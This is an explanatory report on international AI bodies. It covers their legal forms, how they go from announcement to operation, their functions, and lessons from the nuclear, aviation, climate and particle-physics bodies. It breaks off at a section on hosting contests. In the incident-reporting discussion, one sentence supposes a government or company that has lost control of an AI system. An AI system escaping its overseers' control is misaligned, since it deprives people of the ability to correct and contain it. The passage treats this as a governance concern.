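# International AI centres and institutions: their functions in safety, governance and cooperation

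## What an international AI centre is and what it can be asked to do

An international AI centre is a body or office that works on artificial intelligence (AI), is based in one country and serves several countries or international organisations. Governments and United Nations (UN) agencies have set up a number of these centres since 2017, and other governments have offered to host more. Their stated purposes include research, training, testing the safety of advanced models and writing common rules. The host country usually provides the premises, money and legal privileges.

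The term "international AI centre" can refer to an organisation with a founding treaty and member states or to a campus that houses existing agencies. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls an "independent intergovernmental international organization". South Korea plans a Global AI Hub. *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범* (김, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, describes the hub as a campus where staff of international organisations would work together on problems such as climate, health and food.

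A body's name is a poor guide to what it is or does. The UN's "AI Resource Hub", for example, is a searchable online database, according to *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. It is more useful to ask what legal form a body has, how far it has got towards opening, and which jobs it does.

### Five legal forms

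States create a treaty organisation, also called an intergovernmental organisation, by agreeing a treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, supplied a standard definition in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations*: an organisation "established by a treaty or other instrument governed by international law" that has its own international legal personality. Legal personality means that the organisation can hold obligations in its own name and itself owes reparation if it breaks them. It has members, a budget and a secretariat. Its treaty may let it make decisions that bind its members, though many treaties do not, and it cannot bind states that have not joined.

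An existing organisation can instead open an office. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), for example, has a policy centre on the campus of Korea University in Seoul. The parent already has legal personality, staff rules and a budget, so nobody needs to negotiate a new treaty. Under the draft articles, the official acts of an organisation's organs and agents count as acts of the organisation, so the parent is responsible for what its office does. But the office has no member states of its own and should not act outside the parent's mandate. It may also rely on the host for money. South Korea's foreign ministry helped pay for the production of the UNDP Seoul Policy Centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which shows that the ministry has an interest in the office but does not prove that it has influence there.

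UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has "category 2" centres that are "legally outside the Organization" under its *Integrated Comprehensive Strategy for Category 2 Institutes and Centres*. UNESCO pays none of their running costs and accepts no liability for them, but it has a full seat on each governing body, which appoints the director and approves the budget. UNESCO's General Conference of member states approved the terms for these centres in November 2013. The terms capped each agreement at six years, with a review before any renewal, and excluded centres of purely national scope. In return, a centre may use UNESCO's name and logo.

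France has a UNESCO category 2 centre for climate education. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Office for Climate Education becomes UNESCO Category 2 Centre* explains that such centres contribute to UNESCO's goals and that their host states fund them. Slovenia has a category 2 centre for AI in Ljubljana, and Saudi Arabia has one in Riyadh. These centres can do research, teach and advise governments, but they cannot make rules for UNESCO's members. UNESCO is not legally responsible for them, even if they display its logo.

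National institutes can also cooperate through an informal network, without a common body. In June 2026 the standards agencies of South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada signed a memorandum of understanding on AI, as Jhoo reported in *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (2026). AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, work together in a similar way. Members of a network can start at once because each keeps its own staff, budget and legal powers, but they can leave just as quickly. A network with no legal personality cannot employ anyone or oblige members to share their results.

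That leaves the national centre with international partners. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome is close to this form. Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy leads it jointly with UNDP, and the G7 group of large industrial democracies endorsed it, according to UNDP's *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub*. A host that relies on its own ministry and budget can move quickly, but it can also change its mind, and other states have no duty to follow what the centre recommends. (The Rome hub is a reminder that the forms blur at the edges: with a UN agency as co-leader, it is not a purely national centre.)

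### From announcement to operation

A new body usually begins with an announcement. The parties may then sign a letter of intent, which records their wish to cooperate and normally creates no legal obligation. South Korea and six UN agencies signed one for the planned hub in March 2026, and *South Korea's UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (Breeze in Busan, 2026) correctly noted that the country had "not yet secured a UN AI institution". A host-country agreement, by contrast, is binding and settles the body's premises, immunities and tax status. If a treaty founds the body, states must also ratify the treaty. The body then needs staff and a budget before it can start work.

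Signing a treaty commits a state to rather little. Where a treaty is subject to ratification, "signature does not establish consent to be bound", according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A signatory must only refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents by ratifying, and the time between signature and ratification allows its government to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. Entry into force, which South Africa's foreign ministry defines as "the moment in time when a treaty becomes legally binding", comes later and commonly requires a minimum number of ratifications. A state that never signed can still join by accession if the treaty allows it.

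Setting up even a small centre takes time. Slovenia proposed its Ljubljana centre to UNESCO, and a UNESCO technical mission assessed the plan in January 2019. The Executive Board then recommended it to the General Conference, and UNESCO (2019) prepared a resolution for the Conference authorising the Director-General to sign an agreement. The two sides signed in March 2020 (Slovenian Government, *Signing of the agreement to establish an International AI Research Centre*, 2020), and Slovenia's parliament ratified the agreement by 81 votes to none (The Slovenia, *UNESCO opens Artificial Intelligence center in Ljubljana*). The centre opened at the end of March 2021 (Slovenian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Opening of the International Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The process took 26 months from the technical mission to the opening, even though the centre had a single host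 state, a ready-made home inside an existing research institute and no opposition in parliament.

The steps do not always come in this order, and a centre may be operating before all the legal steps are complete. Saudi Arabia's centre for AI research and ethics began work in mid-2023 and concluded its agreement with UNESCO in September 2024. The Saudi cabinet approved its statute only after that, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* reported. The statute gave the centre legal, financial and administrative independence, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute*. The centre was already running programmes before the statute was approved.

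The reverse mistake, taking an announced centre for a working one, is much easier to make. An announcement requires little from the host and brings it prestige immediately, even if the centre never opens. On 21 May 2026 the head of the ITU attended an event in Seoul that the agency lists as *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026). Six months later the South Korean government had not chosen a site; Incheon, one of the bidding cities, expected a decision around February 2027, 김 reported.

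Even bodies that get through all the steps often do little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured the vitality of international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. About 52 percent were alive and functioning, about 10 percent were essentially dead, and nearly 38 percent were what Gray calls zombies, which still existed but were not truly active. Across all fields, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of international organizations*, found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 had died. These figures cover only organisations that states actually created, so the odds are presumably worse for bodies that have only been announced.

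Gray also found that the organisations that stayed active tended to be those whose secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy with some autonomy. Hiring is therefore better evidence that a body is active than a ceremony is. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. It also warns against writing off a stagnant body too soon, because continued meetings can preserve legal authority and working relationships until politics changes. Most AI bodies are too young to have a past record, so they have to be judged on cruder evidence, namely whether they have hired people and spent money, and what they have produced.

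### Seven functions

A body's legal form limits what it may do. Most of what governments ask it to do falls under seven functions.

| Function | What it involves | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Periodic expert review of what is known, written for governments | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews climate science |
| Testing | Evaluating AI models; in joint testing, several national institutes run an agreed evaluation on the same models and compare results | National measurement institutes weigh the same reference masses and compare results |
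| Standard-setting | Writing common technical or procedural rules, voluntary or binding | The International Civil Aviation Organization writes common rules for air travel |
| Dialogue and coordination | Regular meetings where governments explain their plans and try to align them | Finance ministers of the G20 economies meet to discuss economic policy |
| Capacity building | Training, funding, computing access and advice that help countries use and govern AI | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, helps poorer countries obtain vaccines |
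| Verification and enforcement | Checking whether a state or company keeps a commitment, and responding if it does not | IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons |
| Incident reporting and emergency response | Sharing news of dangerous events quickly and acting on it together | Governments notify the World Health Organization of outbreaks that may spread abroad |

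Other lists group the functions differently. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI also listed seven in its interim report of December 2023. The last two functions in its *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) are close to the last two rows of the table, in the opposite order. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts existing proposals into seven models, one of which is joint international research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions. One is control of inputs such as chips and data, which is best treated as a kind of enforcement. Another is the joint development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, which falls outside the seven functions in the table.

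The functions differ greatly in what they demand of states. Scientific assessment and dialogue need some money for salaries and travel, but governments mainly contribute information, and sharing it doesn't limit their freedom of action. Incident reporting also relies on shared information, but a government or company that has just lost control of an AI system has strong reasons to keep quiet. A voluntary system will therefore probably miss some of the most important incidents, and a compulsory one already constrains those who must report.

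Capacity building needs money, especially if it includes access to computing power. So does emergency response, since the experts and equipment must be ready in advance. Testing needs money for skilled staff and computing, as well as access to the models, most of which private companies hold. Ho and colleagues named access to models as a main obstacle for an international safety research project.

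Verification and enforcement require states to accept constraints. They must let outsiders check what they or their companies are doing, and live with the consequences. Standard-setting requires this only when the standards are binding and limit what a state may permit, since states can ignore voluntary ones. Two organisations with "standards" in their founding texts may therefore do very different things. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found early work on AI standards by international bodies but little implementation support, oversight or certification.

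A host can provide a building and a budget on its own, which is enough for an international AI centre to train officials or convene meetings. But inspections in another state require that state's consent, which the host cannot provide.

### Why states might want common bodies

One reason is that the risks cross borders. Ho and colleagues point to AI systems that could help malicious users develop dangerous chemicals or cyberweapons. People in one country can use a model built by a company in another, and the harm may occur in a third. A state that regulates only its own developers therefore remains exposed. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even at home. This is a good argument for shared rules on the most dangerous capabilities, but a weaker one for an international body that deals with every question about AI.

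Duplicated testing is a more mundane problem. If ten governments each want to know whether a new model can help someone build a weapon, each must hire scarce specialists and persuade the company to grant access. Shared tests would let them divide this work. Some duplication is still worth keeping, because a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes, and a government may not want to rely on a foreign institute's findings for its own security. Institutes can get much of the benefit of sharing by agreeing on methods and comparing results, and an informal network may be enough for that.

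Unequal access to AI gives poorer countries their own reason to join an international centre. Many lack the computing power, internet service or trained people to use advanced AI, and Ho and colleagues note that its developers may not focus on those countries' needs. Differences in national rules can add to the problem if developers decline to export to countries with incompatible rules. A centre could pool money and expertise to help. But the same general-purpose system can serve a hospital or a weapons programme, so the states that hold the technology will hesitate to spread it widely, and access alone does little for a country without the infrastructure to use it.

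Competition between states is the hardest case. Suppose two rival states would both prefer a world in which everybody tests models carefully before release, but each fears that if it slows down alone, the other will pull ahead. Both then hurry, and neither gets the result it wanted. Ho and colleagues observe that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, and they expect this pressure may grow as the technology improves. Both states can learn from a scientific report that the danger is real, but they would need verification to know whether the other is keeping its side of a bargain. Competition makes common bodies look most necessary, but dealing with it requires verification, which is the function states find hardest to grant. Ho and colleagues call adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides "highly difficult", while allowing that great powers might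 share an interest in safety.

None of these reasons requires a single world body. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", meaning several institutions that cover different functions and sometimes overlap. That seems sensible, because different kinds of work suit different legal forms. Laboratories can compare test results under a memorandum, and a category 2 centre can train officials with the host's money. Inspectors would almost certainly need a treaty to have a right of entry into another country's data centres.

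## Four older models: the nuclear, aviation, climate and particle-physics bodies

People who propose a new AI body usually describe it as a version of an existing one. They most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in Montreal, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The nuclear comparison is popular enough that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it to draw lessons for AI.

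The four bodies do different jobs, and CERN's joint research falls outside the seven functions. Some feature of its field helped each one, such as a material that inspectors can weigh or a machine too expensive for one country. Each body is a useful comparison for AI only to the extent that AI has an equivalent feature.

### Nuclear inspections

The IAEA's statute, in force since July 1957, requires it to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve a military purpose. Countries that wanted material or equipment through the agency therefore accepted inspections of what they received. The agency calls these inspections, and the accounting that goes with them, safeguards.

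The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, greatly broadened the bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, whoever supplied it. In return, they have a right to take part in the exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. Exporters may not send them nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, unless safeguards apply. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty does not oblige them to admit inspectors.

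Safeguards are at bottom a form of bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, the operator compares what should be there with what is there:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − measured closing inventory

Inspectors check the accounting records, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. They judge how serious a discrepancy is by comparing it with the "significant quantity", which the IAEA (2022) defines in its safeguards glossary as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb. The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg.

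| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make it into weapon components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months |

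The times assume that the country already has the necessary factories and has tested its methods. The agency uses them to help decide how often to inspect, since a yearly check would be of little use against diverted material that can be exploited in ten days.

If the books of a small store show 100 kg of plutonium and inspectors measure 99.9 kg, the difference is far below the 8 kg that counts as one significant quantity and is probably measurement error. But if a large plant processes 8,000 kg a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the error alone could be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The books then cannot rule out a diversion, so inspectors must also rely on seals, cameras and other checks. A determined state can still try to deceive them, and the IAEA's list of concealment methods includes using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another facility during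 an inspection.

Some critics think the threshold is too generous. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would put plutonium at 1 kg. That would make the inspectors' work much harder. Both sides still agree on which materials to weigh, and disagree about the amount that should count as the threshold.

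The bigger weakness was that the bookkeeping covered only what a state chose to declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the NPT with safeguards in force, had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. In 1993 the agency began reforms to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report more of its nuclear-related activities, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It must also let inspectors into more places, often at a day's notice.

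The IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) said that the IAEA had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63. The protocol is optional, and a planned US–Saudi agreement would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium without signing it, although the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that something close to it on some points was being prepared (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*).

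IAEA staff made over 3,000 inspections in 2024, covering more than 1,300 sites (DevelopmentAid, *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*, 2025), but the agency cannot force its way into a building. Its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, can find a country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The Council's members then decide what to do.

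Iran is the current test of this arrangement. The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the same month. A joint statement by four Western governments, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), said that by September 2026 the agency had not seen any of Iran's highly enriched uranium for over a year. The board then reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites on 19 November.

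The agency did its job as an inspectorate when it noticed that it could no longer account for Iran's uranium and told its members. But it could not make Iran cooperate, and no AI inspectorate could force an unwilling state to either.

The agency's safeguards are binding, but its safety standards, which deal with accidents, are mostly recommendations that national regulators may adopt. The standards do bind the agency's own operations and the projects it assists. A separate treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, places legal duties on its parties, but they check on one another by reviewing national reports, and the treaty contains no penalties. Each state is also responsible for protecting its own nuclear material from theft. The IAEA helps on request but has no legal authority over this protection, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. An "IAEA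 for AI safety" could therefore mean either intrusive inspections or guidance and peer review, which would be very different commitments for states.

### Whether AI has a plutonium

The usual objection to the comparison is that AI has no physical material to measure. Hatz found several scholars, including Cha, Chesterman, and Law and Ho, who argue that software is too diffuse and changes too fast for anyone to monitor it as inspectors monitor nuclear material. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control.

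Advanced chips are the obvious AI counterpart to plutonium. Developers need huge numbers of them to train a frontier model, only a few companies can make them, and inspectors can count them. Baker, who studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI, concluded that focusing on chips might reduce the problem to a level that nuclear verification has handled successfully, provided that governments develop the methods in advance. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on hardware but acknowledge that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. And once someone releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, controlling the chips that trained it may no longer help much.

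An AI "significant quantity" would also go out of date, perhaps every year, because the amount of computing needed to reach a given capability falls as developers find better methods. Each revision would reopen the negotiation. Plutonium does not pose this problem, because eight kilograms is as dangerous today as it was in 1970.

The IAEA's compulsory safeguards apply to states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both nuclear-weapon states and let inspectors into some civil facilities voluntarily. An AI agency set up mainly to check those two would therefore have to do something the IAEA never has. Arms control between the superpowers is a closer precedent. Under the 1987 treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases.

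The early nuclear record does not suggest that great powers readily accept such controls. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar deal on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

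*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the IAEA model against three criticisms: that states do not agree about the risk, that AI is intangible, and that the IAEA has itself failed. It says international AI summits and scientific reports should help build a shared view of the risk. It also notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the agency now has 178 of the UN's 193 members. This growth is a good reason not to dismiss an AI agency for starting small. But the IAEA took 13 years to get from its statute to the NPT and another 27 to reach the Additional Protocol, and there may not be that much time for AI.

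Opinion remained divided in late 2026. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends the IAEA's mix of inspections and technical help as a reference for AI. Grossi, who runs the agency, is more doubtful. He told Russia's state news agency that he was no great supporter of what some call AI governance, because it is almost impossible to cover what is happening in Russia, China and the United States at once. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) presented this as opposition to global control. But he asked for common criteria and for work with leading companies to obtain "certain minimum guarantees", so he seems to want narrower measures.

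Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where it fails, since it can show that a nuclear method would not work for AI. That seems right, though it is more a reason to study the IAEA than to copy it.

### Aviation standards and the power to refuse a flight

International flights need common rules for air traffic control, charts and licences. States agreed on this need in the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO says it now manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices, arranged in 19 annexes to the convention.

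A new ICAO standard starts as a proposal, which panels of technical experts turn into a draft. Member states nominate some of these experts, and professional bodies nominate others. One such body is the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), whose *Making SARPs* describes the process. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission reviews the draft, asks all member states for comments and sends a final version to the 36-state Council, which needs a two-thirds majority to adopt it. Member states then have some months to object, and the standard takes effect unless a majority disapprove.

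A change to ICAO's pilot licensing rules is a routine example of this process. Some states had agreed to recognise one another's licences automatically, which the existing rules did not quite allow. The Polish Civil Aviation Authority's *Report on ICAO Council 210th session* records that the Air Navigation Commission proposed an amendment and the Council adopted it by 35 votes to none, with one representative absent. Under the proposal, the change would take effect in July 2017 and states would apply it from 9 November. A standard typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption.

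States can still opt out. Article 38 of the convention requires a state whose rules differ from an international standard to notify ICAO immediately. According to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, this duty does not cover recommended practices. A filed difference warns pilots, airlines and other governments what to expect. The standards are only weakly binding, because a state must either follow them or report that it does not. Even willing states can find it hard to keep up. A working paper submitted to the ICAO Assembly contains a request for the Council to find out why states around the world struggled to meet the dates for certain standards.

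Since 1999 ICAO has also audited its members' governments, though not individual airlines. The auditors check whether the country has an aviation law, whether it employs enough qualified inspectors, and whether those inspectors follow up the problems they find. If the gaps pose an immediate risk, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern" about the country, but it cannot ground aircraft.

Other states can enforce aviation standards by restricting a country's airlines. The Chicago Convention obliges governments to recognise each other's certificates and licences only if the issuing country meets the minimum standards, so a government that distrusts another country's oversight may keep that country's airlines out. The United States rates foreign aviation authorities and stops airlines from poorly rated countries from adding US routes. The European Union publishes a list of airlines that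 it bans or restricts.

In 2015, after ICAO auditors had found serious gaps in Thailand's oversight of its airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. The United States lowered Thailand's safety rating that December. The Thai authorities recertified their airlines, and ICAO lifted its public warning in October 2017. Foreign governments had used ICAO's information to penalise Thailand by withholding access that its airlines badly wanted.

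Market access also gives countries leverage in AI, because companies that build frontier models want customers abroad. A large economy could refuse to admit models from countries that failed an audit. Trager and colleagues proposed an AI organisation in 2023 with ICAO as one of its models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* objects that ICAO lacks the backing of a non-proliferation regime, which the IAEA has in the NPT. This is true, but it understates the strength of the aviation model, in which the threat of exclusion often works faster than a report to the Security Council.

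An aircraft must physically arrive, so a government can turn it away at the border, but it cannot do the same with a model that its citizens have already downloaded. Exclusion also does not help if the danger comes from a system that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, or that a state builds for its army. Aviation has a similar gap, since the Chicago Convention does not apply to military aircraft. Whether a threat of exclusion works also depends on who makes it. Thailand needed access to foreign airports, but a small country that shut out the leading AI models might well hurt itself more than the developer.

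Two years is tolerable for a rule about pilot licences, since aircraft stay in service for decades, but an AI standard that took as long could arrive after several generations of models had been replaced. ICAO's experts can also usually say what a safe aircraft requires, because engineers have investigated crashes for a century. Nobody can yet write an equally dependable specification for a safe frontier model. The aviation model therefore looks most promising for procedures that change slowly, such as how companies report incidents or what a national regulator must be able to do.

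### Climate assessments

The IPCC is a much lighter institution than either of these. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988 to tell governments what scientists know about climate change. According to an IPCC overview, it assesses published literature and does no research of its own.

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting and an outline, which governments approve. The secretariat then asks governments and relevant organisations for nominations, and the IPCC's elected scientific leadership chooses volunteer authors from the nominees. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must reply in writing to every comment on both drafts, and the IPCC later publishes the replies (IPCC, 2024). For the physical-science volume of the sixth assessment, 234 authors replied to more than 78,000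 comments.

IPCC authors also use a fixed vocabulary to state how sure they are. For example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent. Expressions of confidence reflect the quality of the evidence and how far the studies agree, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. A minister can therefore tell a firm result from a plausible one without reading the chapters.

Government delegates then meet the authors to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the much longer full report without discussing each line, and later changes of substance to its chapters are made only for consistency with the summary, according to the IPCC's (2024) fact sheet on approval. In March 2023 delegates from 195 countries spent a week on a single summary. Large emitters and fossil-fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, succeeded in weakening its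 message, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which drew on an account by the only media outlet allowed in the room.

Governments have plenty of chances to shape a report before the line-by-line session, which gets most of the attention. *Politics of approval* traces their influence back to the election of the leadership, the outline and the nomination of authors, and treats the final session as their last opportunity. *Order of scientific assessment* adds that relations between authors reflect wider inequalities of wealth and scientific standing, despite the organisation's attempts to counter them. A scientist from a poor country who joins the author team may still lack the library and research staff available to a colleague from a rich one.

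Still, a government that has spent a week negotiating the summary and has approved each sentence cannot easily dismiss it afterwards as the opinion of activists. Government approval probably makes the summary more cautious than one the scientists would have written alone, but also more useful in a negotiation.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an IPCC for AI in the *Financial Times* in October 2023. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* also draws on the IPCC as a guide to science-based risk assessment. The model is attractive because governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, an expert review is cheap, and no government has to admit inspectors.

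The IPCC could work slowly because the physics of greenhouse gases did not change during its sixth cycle, which ran from 2015 to 2023. A report on what AI models can do, however, may be out of date within months of its last review round. An AI panel could save time by dropping the approval session, but it would lose the government commitment that the session produces.

Climate scientists work largely from public measurements and published papers, while much of the best evidence about frontier models is held by the companies that built them. An AI panel limited to published literature would rely on what those companies chose to release. It could still do useful work on slower-moving questions, such as effects on employment or which kinds of test have proved reliable.

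### CERN's shared machine

After the Second World War, no single European country could easily pay for the accelerators that physicists wanted, and many of the best researchers had left for the United States. Twelve states therefore founded the CERN laboratory by treaty in 1954, on a site near Geneva that later spread across the border into France.

CERN's member states contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, so Germany pays far more than Bulgaria. But each has one vote on the CERN Council, which approves the budget and the research programme. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can, which is prudent when a few members provide most of the funding. CERN builds and runs the accelerators. Universities and institutes from many countries build much of the detector equipment and send the physicists who analyse the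 results.

CERN's members helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring that the CERN Council approved in 1994. The first beams circulated in 2008, and in 2012 two teams, each with thousands of scientists, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. The United States had tried to build a larger collider on its own, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about 2 billion dollars. A treaty and a shared budget make it harder for one parliament to cancel a project partway through.

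Under its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Members give up very little by publishing, because findings such as the mass of the Higgs boson don't help a rival state build a weapon or deprive a company of a product.

The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed CERN as a model for AI research in a *New York Times* article in 2017, and Hatz lists a CERN-style research system among the current proposals. The analogy holds up fairly well for public research, because a large computing cluster is beyond the budget of most universities and many governments. If several states bought one together, academics could run experiments that only companies can afford now, and poorer members might get access that they could not buy alone.

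The particle-physics model works much less well for frontier AI. Particle physicists needed governments because no company expected to make money from a collider, but companies do expect to make money from advanced AI. They already own the computing hardware, and a public laboratory would have to compete with them for chips and staff. A joint laboratory could avoid that competition by working only on safety, but it would then need access to the companies' models.

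Open publication made CERN easy to join, but it would be the hardest part of CERN to copy for AI. If a shared laboratory trained a frontier model and published the weights, it could not recall them after discovering a dangerous use. If it kept the weights secret, its members, who might include military rivals, would have to agree on who could use the model and for what. Hatz reports that Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, and separately Law and Ho, warn against replicating any single existing institution for AI, and CERN's publication rule is a good example of why.

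Politics has disrupted cooperation even at CERN. Russia was never a member, but its physicists worked there for decades. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the CERN Council decided not to renew their cooperation agreement, which lapsed on 30 November 2024. If governments will end joint work on the Higgs boson because of a war, they are unlikely to keep sharing a frontier AI laboratory in similar circumstances.

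## How countries competed to host international bodies before AI, 2009 to 2017

When governments create an international body, they must decide where to put it, and often several of them want to host it. The founding states, or a parent agency such as UNDP, usually begin by publishing their conditions and calling for bids. A committee may compare the bids before the member states choose. Most bidders offer free offices and money on top of the legal privileges that any host must grant.

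In public, bidders tend to present their country as neutral, or as a bridge between rich and poor states, and to point to its experts, airports and international schools. Those from regions with few international bodies ask for a fairer spread. Bidders also hope for prestige, some influence over the body's agenda, well-paid jobs and business for local firms. These motives are not wrong in themselves, since a host that gained nothing would probably lose interest, but they can conflict with the body's interests.

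### Abu Dhabi and the renewable energy agency

States founded the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) at a conference in Bonn in January 2009. Germany wanted the headquarters in Bonn, Austria offered Vienna, and Denmark also bid but withdrew in June. Officials from member countries told Recharge that only Bonn and Masdar City, a new district on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, had serious support.

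The United Arab Emirates (UAE) offered the agency a grant of $136 million over six years, and the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development offered another $50 million in loans for renewable energy projects, according to Solarthermalworld. The agency's offices in Masdar City would be rent-free. The UAE argued that it could connect developing and developed countries, although DW's *UAE on top* (2009) pointed out that it had one of the highest carbon footprints per person in the world. Al Qassemi, who supported the bid, described a UAE team that travelled to lobby presidents and prime ministers, and reported seeing the team win over one visiting head of state.

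Members of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, on 29 June 2009 to choose a host for its headquarters. The National's *UAE to house Irena headquarters* reported that Germany and Austria withdrew their bids moments before the vote. Abu Dhabi got the headquarters, Bonn got a centre for innovation and technology, and Vienna got a liaison office. Germany offered up to €4 million for the Bonn centre. A leaked US diplomatic cable (WikiLeaks, 2009) credits the American delegation with the deal.

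The deal spared the members a divisive vote, but without one it is impossible to tell how much support the UAE had or how much of that support its money had won. The deal also spread a new agency over three cities for diplomatic reasons, an arrangement that someone designing the agency from scratch would probably not have chosen.

### Songdo and the Green Climate Fund

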